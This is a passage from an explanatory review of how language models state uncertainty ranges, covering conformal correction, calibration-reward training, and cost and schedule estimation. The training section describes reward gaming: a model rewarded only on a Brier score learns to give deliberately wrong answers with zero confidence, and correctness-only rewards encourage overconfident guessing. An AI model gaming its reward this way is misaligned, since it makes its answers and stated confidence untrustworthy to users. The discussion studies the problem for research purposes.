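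For summaries, the width of the intervals depended on what the grader was judging. With the method that Sheng and colleagues considered the best compromise, GPT-4o mini's intervals for a summary's consistency with its source were 0.69 points wide and contained 90.9% of the human ratings. Its intervals for coherence contained 89.6% but were 2.62 points wide, on a scale whose ends are only 4 points apart. Intervals that wide can do little more than separate terrible summaries from excellent ones.

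Results were worse for grading step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4o mini on reading-comprehension questions from the DROP dataset, Romano and colleagues' method produced intervals that contained 96.7% of the ratings but were 3.82 points wide, nearly the whole scale. Another method's intervals were 1.86 points wide but contained only 68.9% of the ratings.

Small calibration sets can't fully explain the low coverage, although Sheng and colleagues suggest them as a possible cause because each reasoning dataset had only about 200 examples. In the exact procedure, a small calibration set makes coverage vary between random splits but doesn't lower the average, and these figures are averages over 30 splits. Something else must break the guarantee, such as fitting the intervals and calibrating them on the same cases.

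Some intervals only narrowly missed the human rating. Human ratings take only certain values, so Sheng and colleagues moved the bounds to nearby possible ratings. For example, a range of 2.2 to 3.9, which contains only one whole-number rating, 3, becomes 2 to 4. The adjustment raised coverage on DROP from 68.9% to 78.9% for the narrow method, and on a dataset of logical inferences from 86.0% to 95.5% for another method. Average widths hardly changed.

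The midpoint of the interval was often more accurate than the grader's original grade. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o mini's ratings were off by 1.98 points on average, and the midpoints by 0.49. Much of this gain comes from calibrating on human ratings, which can correct for a grader that is always too strict or too lenient. The midpoints' correlation with the human ranking of the summaries was only somewhat higher than that of the original grades (0.33 versus 0.22).

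Showing the interval to the grader helped less. When its first grade fell outside the interval, the grader often left it unchanged because the next whole number seemed too far away. Once it could use fractions, it usually moved the grade to the nearest bound, for example from 4 to 4.33.

In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) averages the bounds of the same three graders' intervals and then corrects the result on a separate calibration set. Liu reports that this is more stable than using one grader, but the published figures show no gain, since they are almost exactly the averages of the three graders' separate results. On one reasoning dataset, the three graders' intervals covered 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% of the ratings, and the combined intervals covered 74.0%. Coverage should have been at least about 90% if the final correction had worked as the paper's proof says.

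### Answers in words

Most answers from language models are text, and it isn't obvious what widening a text answer would mean. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the two main ways researchers have adapted conformal prediction to text. One gives a set of answers instead of a range. The model generates several answers to each question, and thresholds set using past questions determine when to stop generating and which answers to keep, so that the set contains an acceptable one with, say, 90% probability. A large set signals uncertainty, as a wide interval does. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) identifies the number of generated answers as a complication. If the model never generates the right answer, no threshold can put it in the set.

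The other approach deletes uncertain claims from a long answer. It first splits the text into separate claims and gives each one an uncertainty score. For example, it splits a sentence about the status and age of Paris into one claim about each. It then deletes every claim whose score is above a threshold, which it sets using past answers so that the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability.

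Rubashevskii and colleagues tested claim filtering on texts about eight topics, including cities, films and historical events, with a target of an 80% chance that the remaining claims were all correct. The method deleted roughly 80% to 90% of the claims. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the method should delete fewer claims with better models or better uncertainty scores.

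### Coverage for one kind of case

The guaranteed coverage is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Rubashevskii and colleagues used a single threshold for all topics to filter texts from the model Gemma-3 12B. The share of filtered texts that were fully correct was close to the 80% target overall, but it was 87.7% for films and only 65.1% for artworks.

The same problem occurs in house price predictions made without a language model. Bastos and Paquette (2024), in *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, studied 8,249 homes sold in San Francisco. The raw intervals contained far too few of the sale prices. Conformal correction fixed the overall coverage, but coverage for particular kinds of home was harder to get right. Large and old houses were especially difficult to value, partly because the data didn't show which ones had been renovated.

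If the groups are known in advance, the simplest remedy is to compute a separate correction for each, which requires a calibration set for every group. Eight kinds of renovation with 19 past jobs each would require 152 jobs in total, and each correction would still be as noisy as one computed from 19 jobs.

Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid fixed groups by training a small network to predict the likely size of a question's score from its wording. Dividing each score by this prediction makes the scores of easy and hard questions comparable. For Gemma-3 12B, coverage by topic then ranged from 77.7% to 81.4%, and the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The network needed its own training data, which was 30% of the total in this experiment. Results also varied more between random splits, with standard deviations of roughly 5 to 6.5 points per topic instead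 of 3 to 4.6.

No conformal method can guarantee the right coverage for every possible combination of features, so an analyst has to choose which differences between cases matter most.

### New questions and new models

Exchangeability fails if the new cases differ systematically from the old ones. A correction based on bathroom jobs may be too small for roofs, and one based on a year of stable prices will be too small after timber prices jump. Exchangeability can also fail because of how the past cases were collected. If a contractor calibrates on jobs finished this year, the slowest jobs are missing, and those probably have the largest overruns.

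Bastos and Paquette considered this risk for house prices. The median price was about $1.7 million in both 2020 and 2022 but dropped to $1.38 million in 2023. They report that the change didn't harm coverage. A stricter test would calibrate only on sales up to 2022 and predict those of 2023, because a random split puts some 2023 sales in the calibration set and others in the test set.

When the mix of questions changes, weighting past cases can help. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to give more influence on the correction to past cases that resemble the new one. Rubashevskii and colleagues mention a recent version for language models by Zhexiao Lin and colleagues, which weights calibration questions by their similarity to the new one.

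Weighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 20 of 100 past jobs are roofs, and for a new roof job, those 20 get a weight of 1 and the other 80 get 0.1. The standard formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, so the 100 jobs count as only about 38 equally weighted ones. The guarantee also depends on having the right weights. Weighting doesn't help if the same kind of job has become harder to predict, because no past job reflects the new errors.

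An online version handles gradual change by adjusting the correction after every outcome. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this one in 2021:

new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 0.10 and γ at 0.02, each miss lowers α by 0.018 and widens the next interval, while each hit raises α by 0.002. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the miss rate settles around 10%.

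This works without exchangeability, but only over the long run. With these settings, the miss rate after T forecasts is guaranteed to be within 46/T of the target, so guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points takes 920 forecasts, though the miss rate will usually come that close sooner. The method suits daily sales forecasts, where the outcome arrives the next day, but is of little use for kitchen renovations, because a contractor may learn only a few final costs a year.

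A new model version needs a new calibration, even if the questions stay the same. Rerunning the old questions and recomputing the scores is easy, but if the new model was trained on the answers, its ranges will be better for those questions than for new ones, and the correction will be too small. Search tools cause the same problem if they can find the outcomes. A safer calibration set contains only outcomes that became known after the model's training ended, or private records such as a contractor's own invoices. A new prompt also requires recalibration. The calibration set should exclude the questions used to choose the prompt, since the prompt probably does unusually well on them.

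### Ranges too wide to use

Conformal prediction can correct the coverage of intervals, but it can't add information to them. In Epstein and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's corrected 90% intervals had an average score of 20.8, measured in powers of ten. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 20 points for each power of ten by which the answer falls outside. If one answer in ten fell outside, by an average of four powers of ten (a little more than for the raw intervals), the penalties would account for 8 of the 20.8 points. The average interval would then be about 13 powers of ten wide, such as from a thousand to ten quadrillion.

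A few absurd answers probably cause much of this width, since a fixed correction has to be large enough for the worst tenth of the questions and widens the intervals for easy questions by the same amount. The most effective remedy is better raw intervals. Romano and colleagues compared conformal methods on 11 datasets, and all the methods had coverage close to 90%. Intervals of one fixed width around a neural network's prediction averaged 2.16 units wide, while those based on quantiles, which were already wider for harder cases, averaged 1.40. The equivalent for a language model is to give it past costs, a signed quote or a more precise description of the job, which takes time and sometimes money.

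The level requested from the model can also differ from the final level, because the correction determines the final coverage. Romano and colleagues, and Sesia and Candès, got narrower final intervals by having their statistical models predict less extreme quantiles than the final level called for. Similarly, one could ask a language model for 80% intervals and widen them to reach 90% coverage. Nobody appears to have tested this on language models, and comparing several requested levels requires past cases outside the calibration set.

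Lowering the final level always narrows the range, or at least never widens it. If the model's stated range stays at 80–120, the 19 renovations give these corrected ranges:

| Nominal level | Rank of the score | Score | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 0.16 | 68–141 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.25 | 62–154 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.41 | 53–181 |

The 80% range is about 40% narrower than the 95% range, but it will miss on one job in five instead of one in twenty. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a miss. A household with savings may accept the risk of an overrun, while one borrowing up to its limit may need the upper bound of 181, even if the range looks uselessly wide.

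## Training models to state calibrated ranges

Training can change the ranges a model gives, whereas conformal prediction resizes them afterwards. Most work on this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model gives several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward, and an update makes the high-reward answers more likely. Whether the model learns to express uncertainty depends on what the reward measures.

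### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so it can claim 99% for a wild guess without penalty.

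Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper score for single probabilities. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04.

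Their theorem says that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right. If that probability is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, a better answer always earns a higher expected reward, and the model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

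The Brier score alone would not have this property. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn a perfect 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on the Brier score alone fell below 0.1% accuracy on all four datasets.

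Doubling the Brier term in the RLCR reward makes a deliberate error the better choice whenever the chance of being right, p, is below 50%. On the hardest questions in one dataset, training with the doubled term gave 9.6% accuracy, compared with 21.0% for the correctness-only reward and 20.3% for RLCR's own weighting. With a weight of k on the Brier term, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the most weight it can give calibration without ever favoring a deliberate error.

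### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant ones. They trained it separately on mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table also includes a classifier, a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. They built two versions of the classifier, and the table shows the one that did better on new subjects.

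| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, new subjects | Calibration error, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
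| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on the subject it was trained on. Its calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. On these, RLCR roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.40 to 0.45 in the untrained model to 0.21, while correctness-only training slightly increased it. An error of 0.21 means that stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

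The drawback was larger in a variant where Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty and then applied RLCR. This reduced the calibration error on new subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions. On HotpotQA, asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without this analysis had an error of 0.09.

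### Scoring several numeric answers together

RLCR doesn't directly apply to numeric estimates, because an estimate of a cost, for example, is almost never exactly right. Training could instead reward estimates for being close to the true value, but if the reward is the negative squared error, the model does best by always giving the mean of the possible outcomes. Its repeated answers then lose the spread that would have shown its uncertainty.

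Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead score a group of answers as one distribution. The model gives 12 estimates for each input, and the group's reward is the negative of its CRPS:

group reward = −(average distance from the true value) + ½ × (average distance between two estimates)

The second average includes each estimate paired with itself. Each estimate's reward is the amount by which the group reward would fall without it. Suppose the true value is 5 and the estimates are 3, 4 and 8. The group reward is −0.89. It would be −1.25 without either the 8 or the 4, and −1 without the 3. The 8 is the furthest from the true value, but its reward is the same as the 4's (0.36) and higher than the 3's (0.11), because it is the only estimate above the true value.

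Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the speed or memory use of programs and three properties of molecules. They compared their reward with several alternatives, including fine-tuning on the correct numbers and reinforcement learning with squared error. Their reward gave more accurate central predictions than the alternatives on all five datasets, although the lead on one molecular dataset was not statistically significant. Specialized chemistry models that use the three-dimensional structure of molecules were more accurate.

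Coverage of the 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for fine-tuning and 42 for squared error. These figures were measured after rescaling the spread of each method's estimates, so they don't show that the model's raw estimates were calibrated.

The raw estimates were much too close together. On the dataset for lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), their standard deviation was 0.128, while the typical error of their average was 0.776. If the errors follow a bell curve, a raw 90% interval would have contained about a fifth of the true values. On the other two molecular datasets, the typical error was about three times and eight times the standard deviation.

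The training still helped, because rescaling can fix the average width but can't make the spread larger specifically for inputs that are harder to predict. Park and colleagues found that the spread of their model's estimates followed its errors more closely than the spread from the other two methods. The training therefore improved discrimination, and the rescaling fixed much of the miscalibration.

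On one of the program datasets, fine-tuning had the better CRPS, at 0.307 against 0.339. Park and colleagues explain that their model's estimates were too concentrated for a few difficult programs, and that the order reverses without the worst 2% of cases. That is a weak defence for a method meant to express uncertainty, because it should produce wide intervals when its estimates could be far off.

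*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) derives confidence scores from the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward. If the reward depends on numeric error, the critic's prediction indicates how accurate an estimate is likely to be. These scores would still need converting into bounds.

### Probabilities for bins and for several answers

A model can also learn to spread probability over preset bins. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a program would run on a graphics processor than a reference version. The model assigned probabilities to eight speedup bins. One of the three rewards depended only on whether the bin the model rated most likely was correct. The second added a Brier score, which treats the bins as unrelated, and the third added a CRPS, which penalizes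 probability in a wrong bin less if that bin is close to the right one.

| Reward | Change in calibration error (0.441 before training) | Change in forecast error (0.643 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin plus CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct bin plus Brier | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Khan and colleagues had expected CRPS to be more useful for ranking programs by speed, but Brier did better at both ranking and calibration, probably because the two terms had very different weights. If the model puts all its probability one bin away from the right one, the Brier penalty is 1 and the CRPS penalty is 1/7. For near misses, CRPS therefore added little to the reward for the correct bin, which would explain why those two rows look similar. A fair test would give both penalties the same typical size.

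The forecast error, which is the average distance between the most likely bin's speedup and the actual speedup, rose under all three rewards. The rise can't be attributed to the calibration terms, since it also occurred without them.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to three answers per question, each with its own probability. On medical diagnosis, where several answers could be correct, the probabilities were well calibrated, with an error of 0.04 across the answers. But the model's first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer version.

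On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. It still did this after training, and the calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The same could happen if a model listed three possible costs for a renovation. Bins avoid the problem if the outer ones are open-ended, because the bins then cover every possible cost and their probabilities should add up to 100%.

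### The log interval score as a reward

Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their logarithmic interval score as a reward in future work, but nobody appears to have tried it yet. In the closest test, by Park and colleagues, a small network attached to a language model learned quantiles with the pinball loss, from which the interval score is built. Its central predictions were less accurate than those from squared-error reinforcement learning on all five datasets. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because no model in the comparison wrote out ranges.

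One advantage of the proposal over RLCR is that it needs no separate reward for correctness. A model trained on the Brier score alone can choose an answer that is certain to be wrong, because its confidence refers to its own answer. An interval refers to a quantity that the model can't choose. The score also applies to a single written range, so it doesn't require 12 estimates.

The main practical difficulty in training models to state calibrated ranges is noise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. The right forecast is 50%, but after any one toss, a forecast that leaned toward the side that came up scores higher. Likewise, a narrow range that happens to contain the true value can score higher than a sensible one.

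*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO, a common training algorithm, causes overconfidence when outcomes are random. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. The paper identifies this division as a source of bias.

This could be serious for the upper bound of a 90% interval. Lowering the correct bound by one unit gains 1 point in 95% of cases and loses 19 points in the other 5%, so the expected gain is zero. If a group of answers differs only in the upper bound, the division makes the gains and losses about the same size. Training would then push the bound down towards the median, because lowering it brings a gain in 95% of cases. Tan and colleagues left out the division, and doing the same here would be a sensible precaution.

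A few extreme misses could also dominate a training update. At the 90% level, a range that misses by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit error gets a penalty of about 138, while the width of a range like 70–150 adds only 0.76. Capping the penalty would keep such misses from dominating, but the score would no longer be proper, and a model expecting a very large miss would have less reason to widen its range. The penalty for an unreadable answer has to be at least as large as the penalty for a bad miss, or the model could learn to skip hard questions.

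### Training compared with later correction

| | Reinforcement learning | Conformal correction |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 15,000 to 20,000 questions for RLCR, 6,000 programs for each of Park and colleagues' program datasets | At least 9 for 90% intervals, preferably 100 or more |
| Access | The model's weights | Only the ranges it states |
| Computing | One to two days on four data-centre GPUs per run in Park and colleagues' tests | Negligible |
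| Guarantee | None for coverage | Average coverage, if past and new cases are exchangeable |
| Telling hard cases from easy ones | Can improve | Little or no change |

RLCR's theorem describes the answers that would earn the highest reward, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, because training may not reach those answers, as the remaining errors on new subjects show. There is hardly any evidence that training on numeric ranges transfers to new subjects. Park and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, and Khan and colleagues tested new programs from the same six tasks they had used in training. Nobody has shown that training on renovation costs, for example, would improve ranges for software schedules.

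Studies comparing training with later correction cover single probabilities, not ranges, and their results don't clearly favour training. In Damani and colleagues' test, RLCR was only slightly better calibrated than the classifier on new subjects, and on mathematics the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate calibrator for event forecasts that outperformed fine-tuning the forecasting model. It recommends comparing training and correction with the same data, model and computing budget, because a simple correction might achieve much of the improvement credited to training.

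Correction is the practical choice for anyone using a commercial model. Training makes more sense for an organization that has an open-weight model and thousands of finished cases of the same kind, such as an insurer with repair bills. The organization should still keep some cases out of training to use for a conformal correction afterwards.

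## Estimating costs and timelines

The running example so far has been renovation costs, but nearly all the tests used other quantities. Costs and durations have their own difficulties because they can overrun by much more than they can undershoot, the work often changes after the estimate, and people may adjust the work to fit the number they heard. Software developers have given ranges for their own work for decades, so the record of human estimates is fairly detailed. The published tests of language models' time and effort estimates covered only single numbers, not ranges.

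### Long right tails

A job planned for ten days can't finish more than ten days early, but it can run late by any amount. The lognormal distribution is a convenient way to model this asymmetry. With a median of 10 days and a σ of 0.6, the most likely duration is about 7 days, the mean is about 12 days, and the 90% interval is about 3.7 to 26.8 days.

Someone could call 7, 10 or 12 days "the estimate". Magne Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates* reports on two studies, one of 42 software companies and one of 423 developers, in which people meant widely different things by an effort estimate and often didn't say which they meant. In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, Jørgensen accepts single numbers as long as the estimator specifies where in the distribution they lie. A prompt should likewise ask for the median or the mean instead of "an estimate".

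For a skewed quantity, a range made by dividing and multiplying the median by the same factor usually fits better than a plus-or-minus range. The interval above uses a factor of about 2.7 around a median of 10 days. A plus-or-minus range with the same median and upper bound would start at −6.8 days.

Ratios fit less well when part of the cost is fixed. Suppose a kitchen remodel has a signed quote for $80,000 and about $20,000 of unpriced work, which could cost anywhere from half to twice that amount. The total then runs from $90,000 to $120,000. Applying the same factor of two to the whole $100,000 would give $50,000 to $200,000.

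### Changing scope and self-fulfilling estimates

Two people estimating the same project may interpret its requirements differently. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken gave 19 teams from one company the same twelve-page specification for a web-based system. The teams' estimates ranged from 88 to 5,200 hours, largely because their interpretations differed so much.

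The request to a model therefore has to define the job. A contractor wants an estimate for the kitchen as described today, and checking that estimate later means removing the owner's additions from the final bill. The household wants an estimate for whatever the owner ends up building, which should have a wider range. Any past jobs in the prompt or the calibration set should use the same definition.

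The estimate can also change the outcome. The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, points out that it is hard to tell whether an estimate was accurate or people worked to hit it. A contractor who hears "$120,000" may choose cheaper tiles to stay below that figure, or find uses for money left over. Either would make the forecast look better than it was. This effect also weakens a conformal correction, because past jobs whose contractors never saw the model's range may differ from future jobs whose contractors do.

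### When one upper bound is enough

A household deciding how much to set aside for a renovation needs only an upper bound, such as the 80% quantile, which the cost has a one-in-five chance of exceeding. If the median cost is $100,000 and σ is 0.3, this is about $129,000.

The upper end of an equal-tailed 80% interval is the 90% quantile (about $147,000 here), not the 80% quantile. A request for a single bound should include the chance of exceeding it.

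The right chance depends on the consequences. Suppose each dollar of shortfall does four times as much harm as each dollar set aside unnecessarily. The same trade-off as in the interval score then makes the 80% quantile the best reserve. In general:

best quantile = harm per dollar short / (harm per dollar short + harm per dollar unused)

This applies the pinball loss in practice. If a shortfall did nineteen times as much harm as an equal surplus, the formula would give the 95% quantile.

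Many project budgets include a flat percentage for contingencies. *Room to Manoeuvre*, a paper on project reserves, cites a 2006 survey in which 77% of practitioners used one. A 10% reserve could be ample for repainting a house but far too little for opening up its old walls.

A single bound is also easier to check, because only overruns count as misses. A conformal correction needs at least four past jobs for an 80% upper bound, compared with nine for a 90% interval, although a correction from four jobs would be very noisy. An interval is better when an early finish or a low cost also matters, as an early finish does for a contractor scheduling the next crew.

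### The ranges of software professionals

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found that 60% to 80% of software projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30% to 40%. A well-known consultancy report gives an average of 89%. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, a summary of a later article by Jørgensen, puts typical overruns at about 30%, little changed since the 1980s.

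Ranges could in principle allow for this, but developers' ranges are usually too narrow. The table combines results from Jørgensen and Moløkken's summary of earlier research with those in Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken's *Better Sure than Safe?*

| Estimators | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Student programmers, small tasks | 98% | about 60%, or 70% after training |
| 12 professionals, 30 maintenance tasks each | 90% | 64% on the first ten tasks, 81% on the last ten |
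| 13 student projects, 195 activities | 90% | 62% |
| 3 industrial projects, 49 activities | "almost certain" | 35% |
| 20 professionals, one project | 90% | 10% |

The last figure looks the worst but is the weakest evidence, because all 20 people estimated the same project and the 18 misses reflect a single outcome. That project had taken about 2,400 hours after an original estimate of 1,240. The industrial projects are more informative. In one of them, the average width of the ranges was 0.35 times the estimate, but covering 90% of the activities would have required a width of about 3.0 times the estimate. For a 100-hour activity, that means a range about 300 hours wide instead of 35.

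Feedback helped to a limited extent. The 12 professionals learned the actual effort after every task, but their ranges still included it only 81% of the time on the last ten tasks.

Developers also seem to pay little attention to the requested confidence level. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen paid 62 developers to estimate the effort for a software system. Half gave 98% ranges and half gave 80% ranges. The median width was 0.44 times the estimate for the 98% ranges and 0.40 times for the 80% ranges. Based on error records from real projects, the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ranges. In an earlier study of 105 students by Jørgensen and colleagues, 99% ranges were no wider than other students' 50% ranges.

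GPT-4o-mini's coverage also stayed about the same across confidence levels. Jørgensen suggests that people ignore the level, which would be a different fault from overconfidence. But each participant in these experiments saw only one level, and Jørgensen and colleagues expect that most developers would give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both. The equivalent of asking for both with a model is to request several percentiles in one answer.

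Some developers also choose narrow ranges deliberately. One told Jørgensen and colleagues that very wide ranges would look like "a total lack of competence" and be useless to the project manager.

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) provides a counterexample from 69 large Norwegian government projects. Their median estimates were fairly accurate and unbiased, and their ranges were reasonably well calibrated. However, the ranges didn't distinguish riskier projects from safer ones (poor discrimination), so they were of little help in deciding which projects needed closer attention.

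### Starting from similar past projects

Jørgensen and Moløkken retell a story from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A team writing a school curriculum estimated that a first version of its textbook would take between 18 months and three years. The leader then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar teams had taken. Most of the teams the expert could recall never finished, and the rest took five to nine years, with a median of seven. The expert already knew this when the team made its estimate but hadn't used it.

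Kahneman distinguished the inside view, in which people plan a project from its own details, from the outside view, in which they start from the outcomes of similar projects. If more than 5% of similar projects never finish, the duration has no finite 95th percentile. The user should then ask the model for the probability that the project finishes and a range for its duration if it does.

People may know past outcomes and still not use them. In their experiment with the 19 teams, Jørgensen and Moløkken had nine teams first recall how far similar projects had overrun, but not the other ten. All the teams then gave a minimum and a maximum that they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort.

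| | Average minimum, as a share of the estimate | Average maximum, as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 71% | 150% |
| Recalled past overruns first | 88% | 146% |

The teams that recalled overruns raised their minimums, which made sense because hardly any of their past projects had come in well under the estimate. But they didn't raise their maximums, even though on average they recalled that 34% of similar projects had overrun by more than 50%. At that rate, about a third of projects would exceed a maximum of 146% of the estimate.

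In an article for InfoQ, Jørgensen therefore recommends setting the minimum and maximum from past estimation errors instead of judgment, which is also the idea behind conformal correction. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models make the teams' mistake when a prompt lists past overruns, but a user can check for it. If four of the last twenty kitchens cost more than 1.5 times their first estimate, a 95th percentile of 1.3 times the new estimate is almost certainly too low.

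### How long models think their own work will take

Models that act as agents may have to plan their own time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from writing a haiku to building a regular-expression engine, and then timed the work. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The two small open-weight models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with it.

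These results don't show how uncertain the models were, because the prompt called for a single number and the scoring reduced any range to its midpoint. The prompt's format examples, "30 seconds" and "2 minutes", may also have pulled the estimates upward, since many of the tasks took less than 20 seconds.

Six more tasks required several steps and tool use. The table shows the actual time and the ratio of estimated to actual time.

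| Task | GPT-5, actual time | GPT-5, ratio | GPT-4o, actual time | GPT-4o, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 s | 6.8 | 8 s | 11 |
| Debug a project | 44 s | 9.5 | 12 s | 15 |
| Analyze data | 41 s | 5.9 | 616 s | 0.4 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 s | 8.0 | 615 s | 0.8 |
| Refactor old code | 67 s | 7.1 | 609 s | 0.5 |
| Write tests | 57 s | 26 | 611 s | 2.0 |

Garikaparthi summarizes the errors as five- to tenfold, which describes most of GPT-5's estimates but not GPT-4o's. GPT-4o completed only a third of the tasks. Four of its runs ended just after ten minutes, probably because of a time limit, so their error ratios compare the estimate with a cut-off rather than with the time the work would have taken.

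GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 at minimal reasoning effort to 3.8 at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the fall to longer running times, which happened to be closer to the estimates. Telling GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task seemed to help more. Its average ratio fell from 13.2 on five tasks before the feedback to 2.3 on five different tasks afterwards, although the second set may have been easier to estimate.

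A model can't observe its own speed, which depends partly on hardware and network delays. Garikaparthi recommends logging actual running times and looking up similar tasks, which applies the outside view to software agents. The log would also provide a calibration set for time ranges.

### Models' estimates of human work

Estimating how long people take should be easier, because the training data contain many examples. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this while developing another method. That method infers a task's difficulty from which AI models succeed at it, then converts difficulty into human time using 170 tasks with known human times from the evaluator METR. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. This gives some support for thinking about durations in ratios.

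Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate, from each task's description, how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, human annotators had sorted the issues into four categories from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer categories well. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

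The Cybench result may exaggerate the models' error. The recorded times are those of the first team to solve each task in a competition, so a correct estimate for a typical expert would be longer. BRIDGE came within a factor of two of the recorded time on 92.3% of the Cybench tasks included, but it can't replace a model's estimate for an ordinary job because it needs results from many models that have already attempted the task.

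Software teams often estimate in story points, which rate the size of a task relative to the team's other tasks. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with versions fine-tuned on earlier records from each of four projects. On the largest project, where the median was 3 points, fine-tuning cut the average error from 17.1 points to 4.3.

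A model can't infer what a team means by 3 points without examples from that team, so the original model's errors aren't surprising. Fine-tuning didn't improve every result. On the project with only 73 records, the share of estimates within 50% of the recorded value fell from 47% to 33%, probably a difference of two stories in a test set of 15. Bui and colleagues also compared the estimates with the points teams had recorded, not with hours worked, so the tests measure agreement with human estimates, and a model that matched a team's estimates perfectly would reproduce any excess optimism in them.

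Both studies requested single numbers. No coverage figures appear to have been published for language models' cost ranges in construction, medical or software projects. OPENESTIMATE's salary and funding questions come closest, but they concern averages over many workers or companies, not the cost of a single project.

### Adding up the parts

A common way to estimate a large job is to divide it into tasks, estimate each one and add the results. For ranges, simple addition is usually wrong. Suppose ten tasks each have a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 3 days. The mean of the total is 100 days. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

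√(10 × 3² × (1 + 9ρ))

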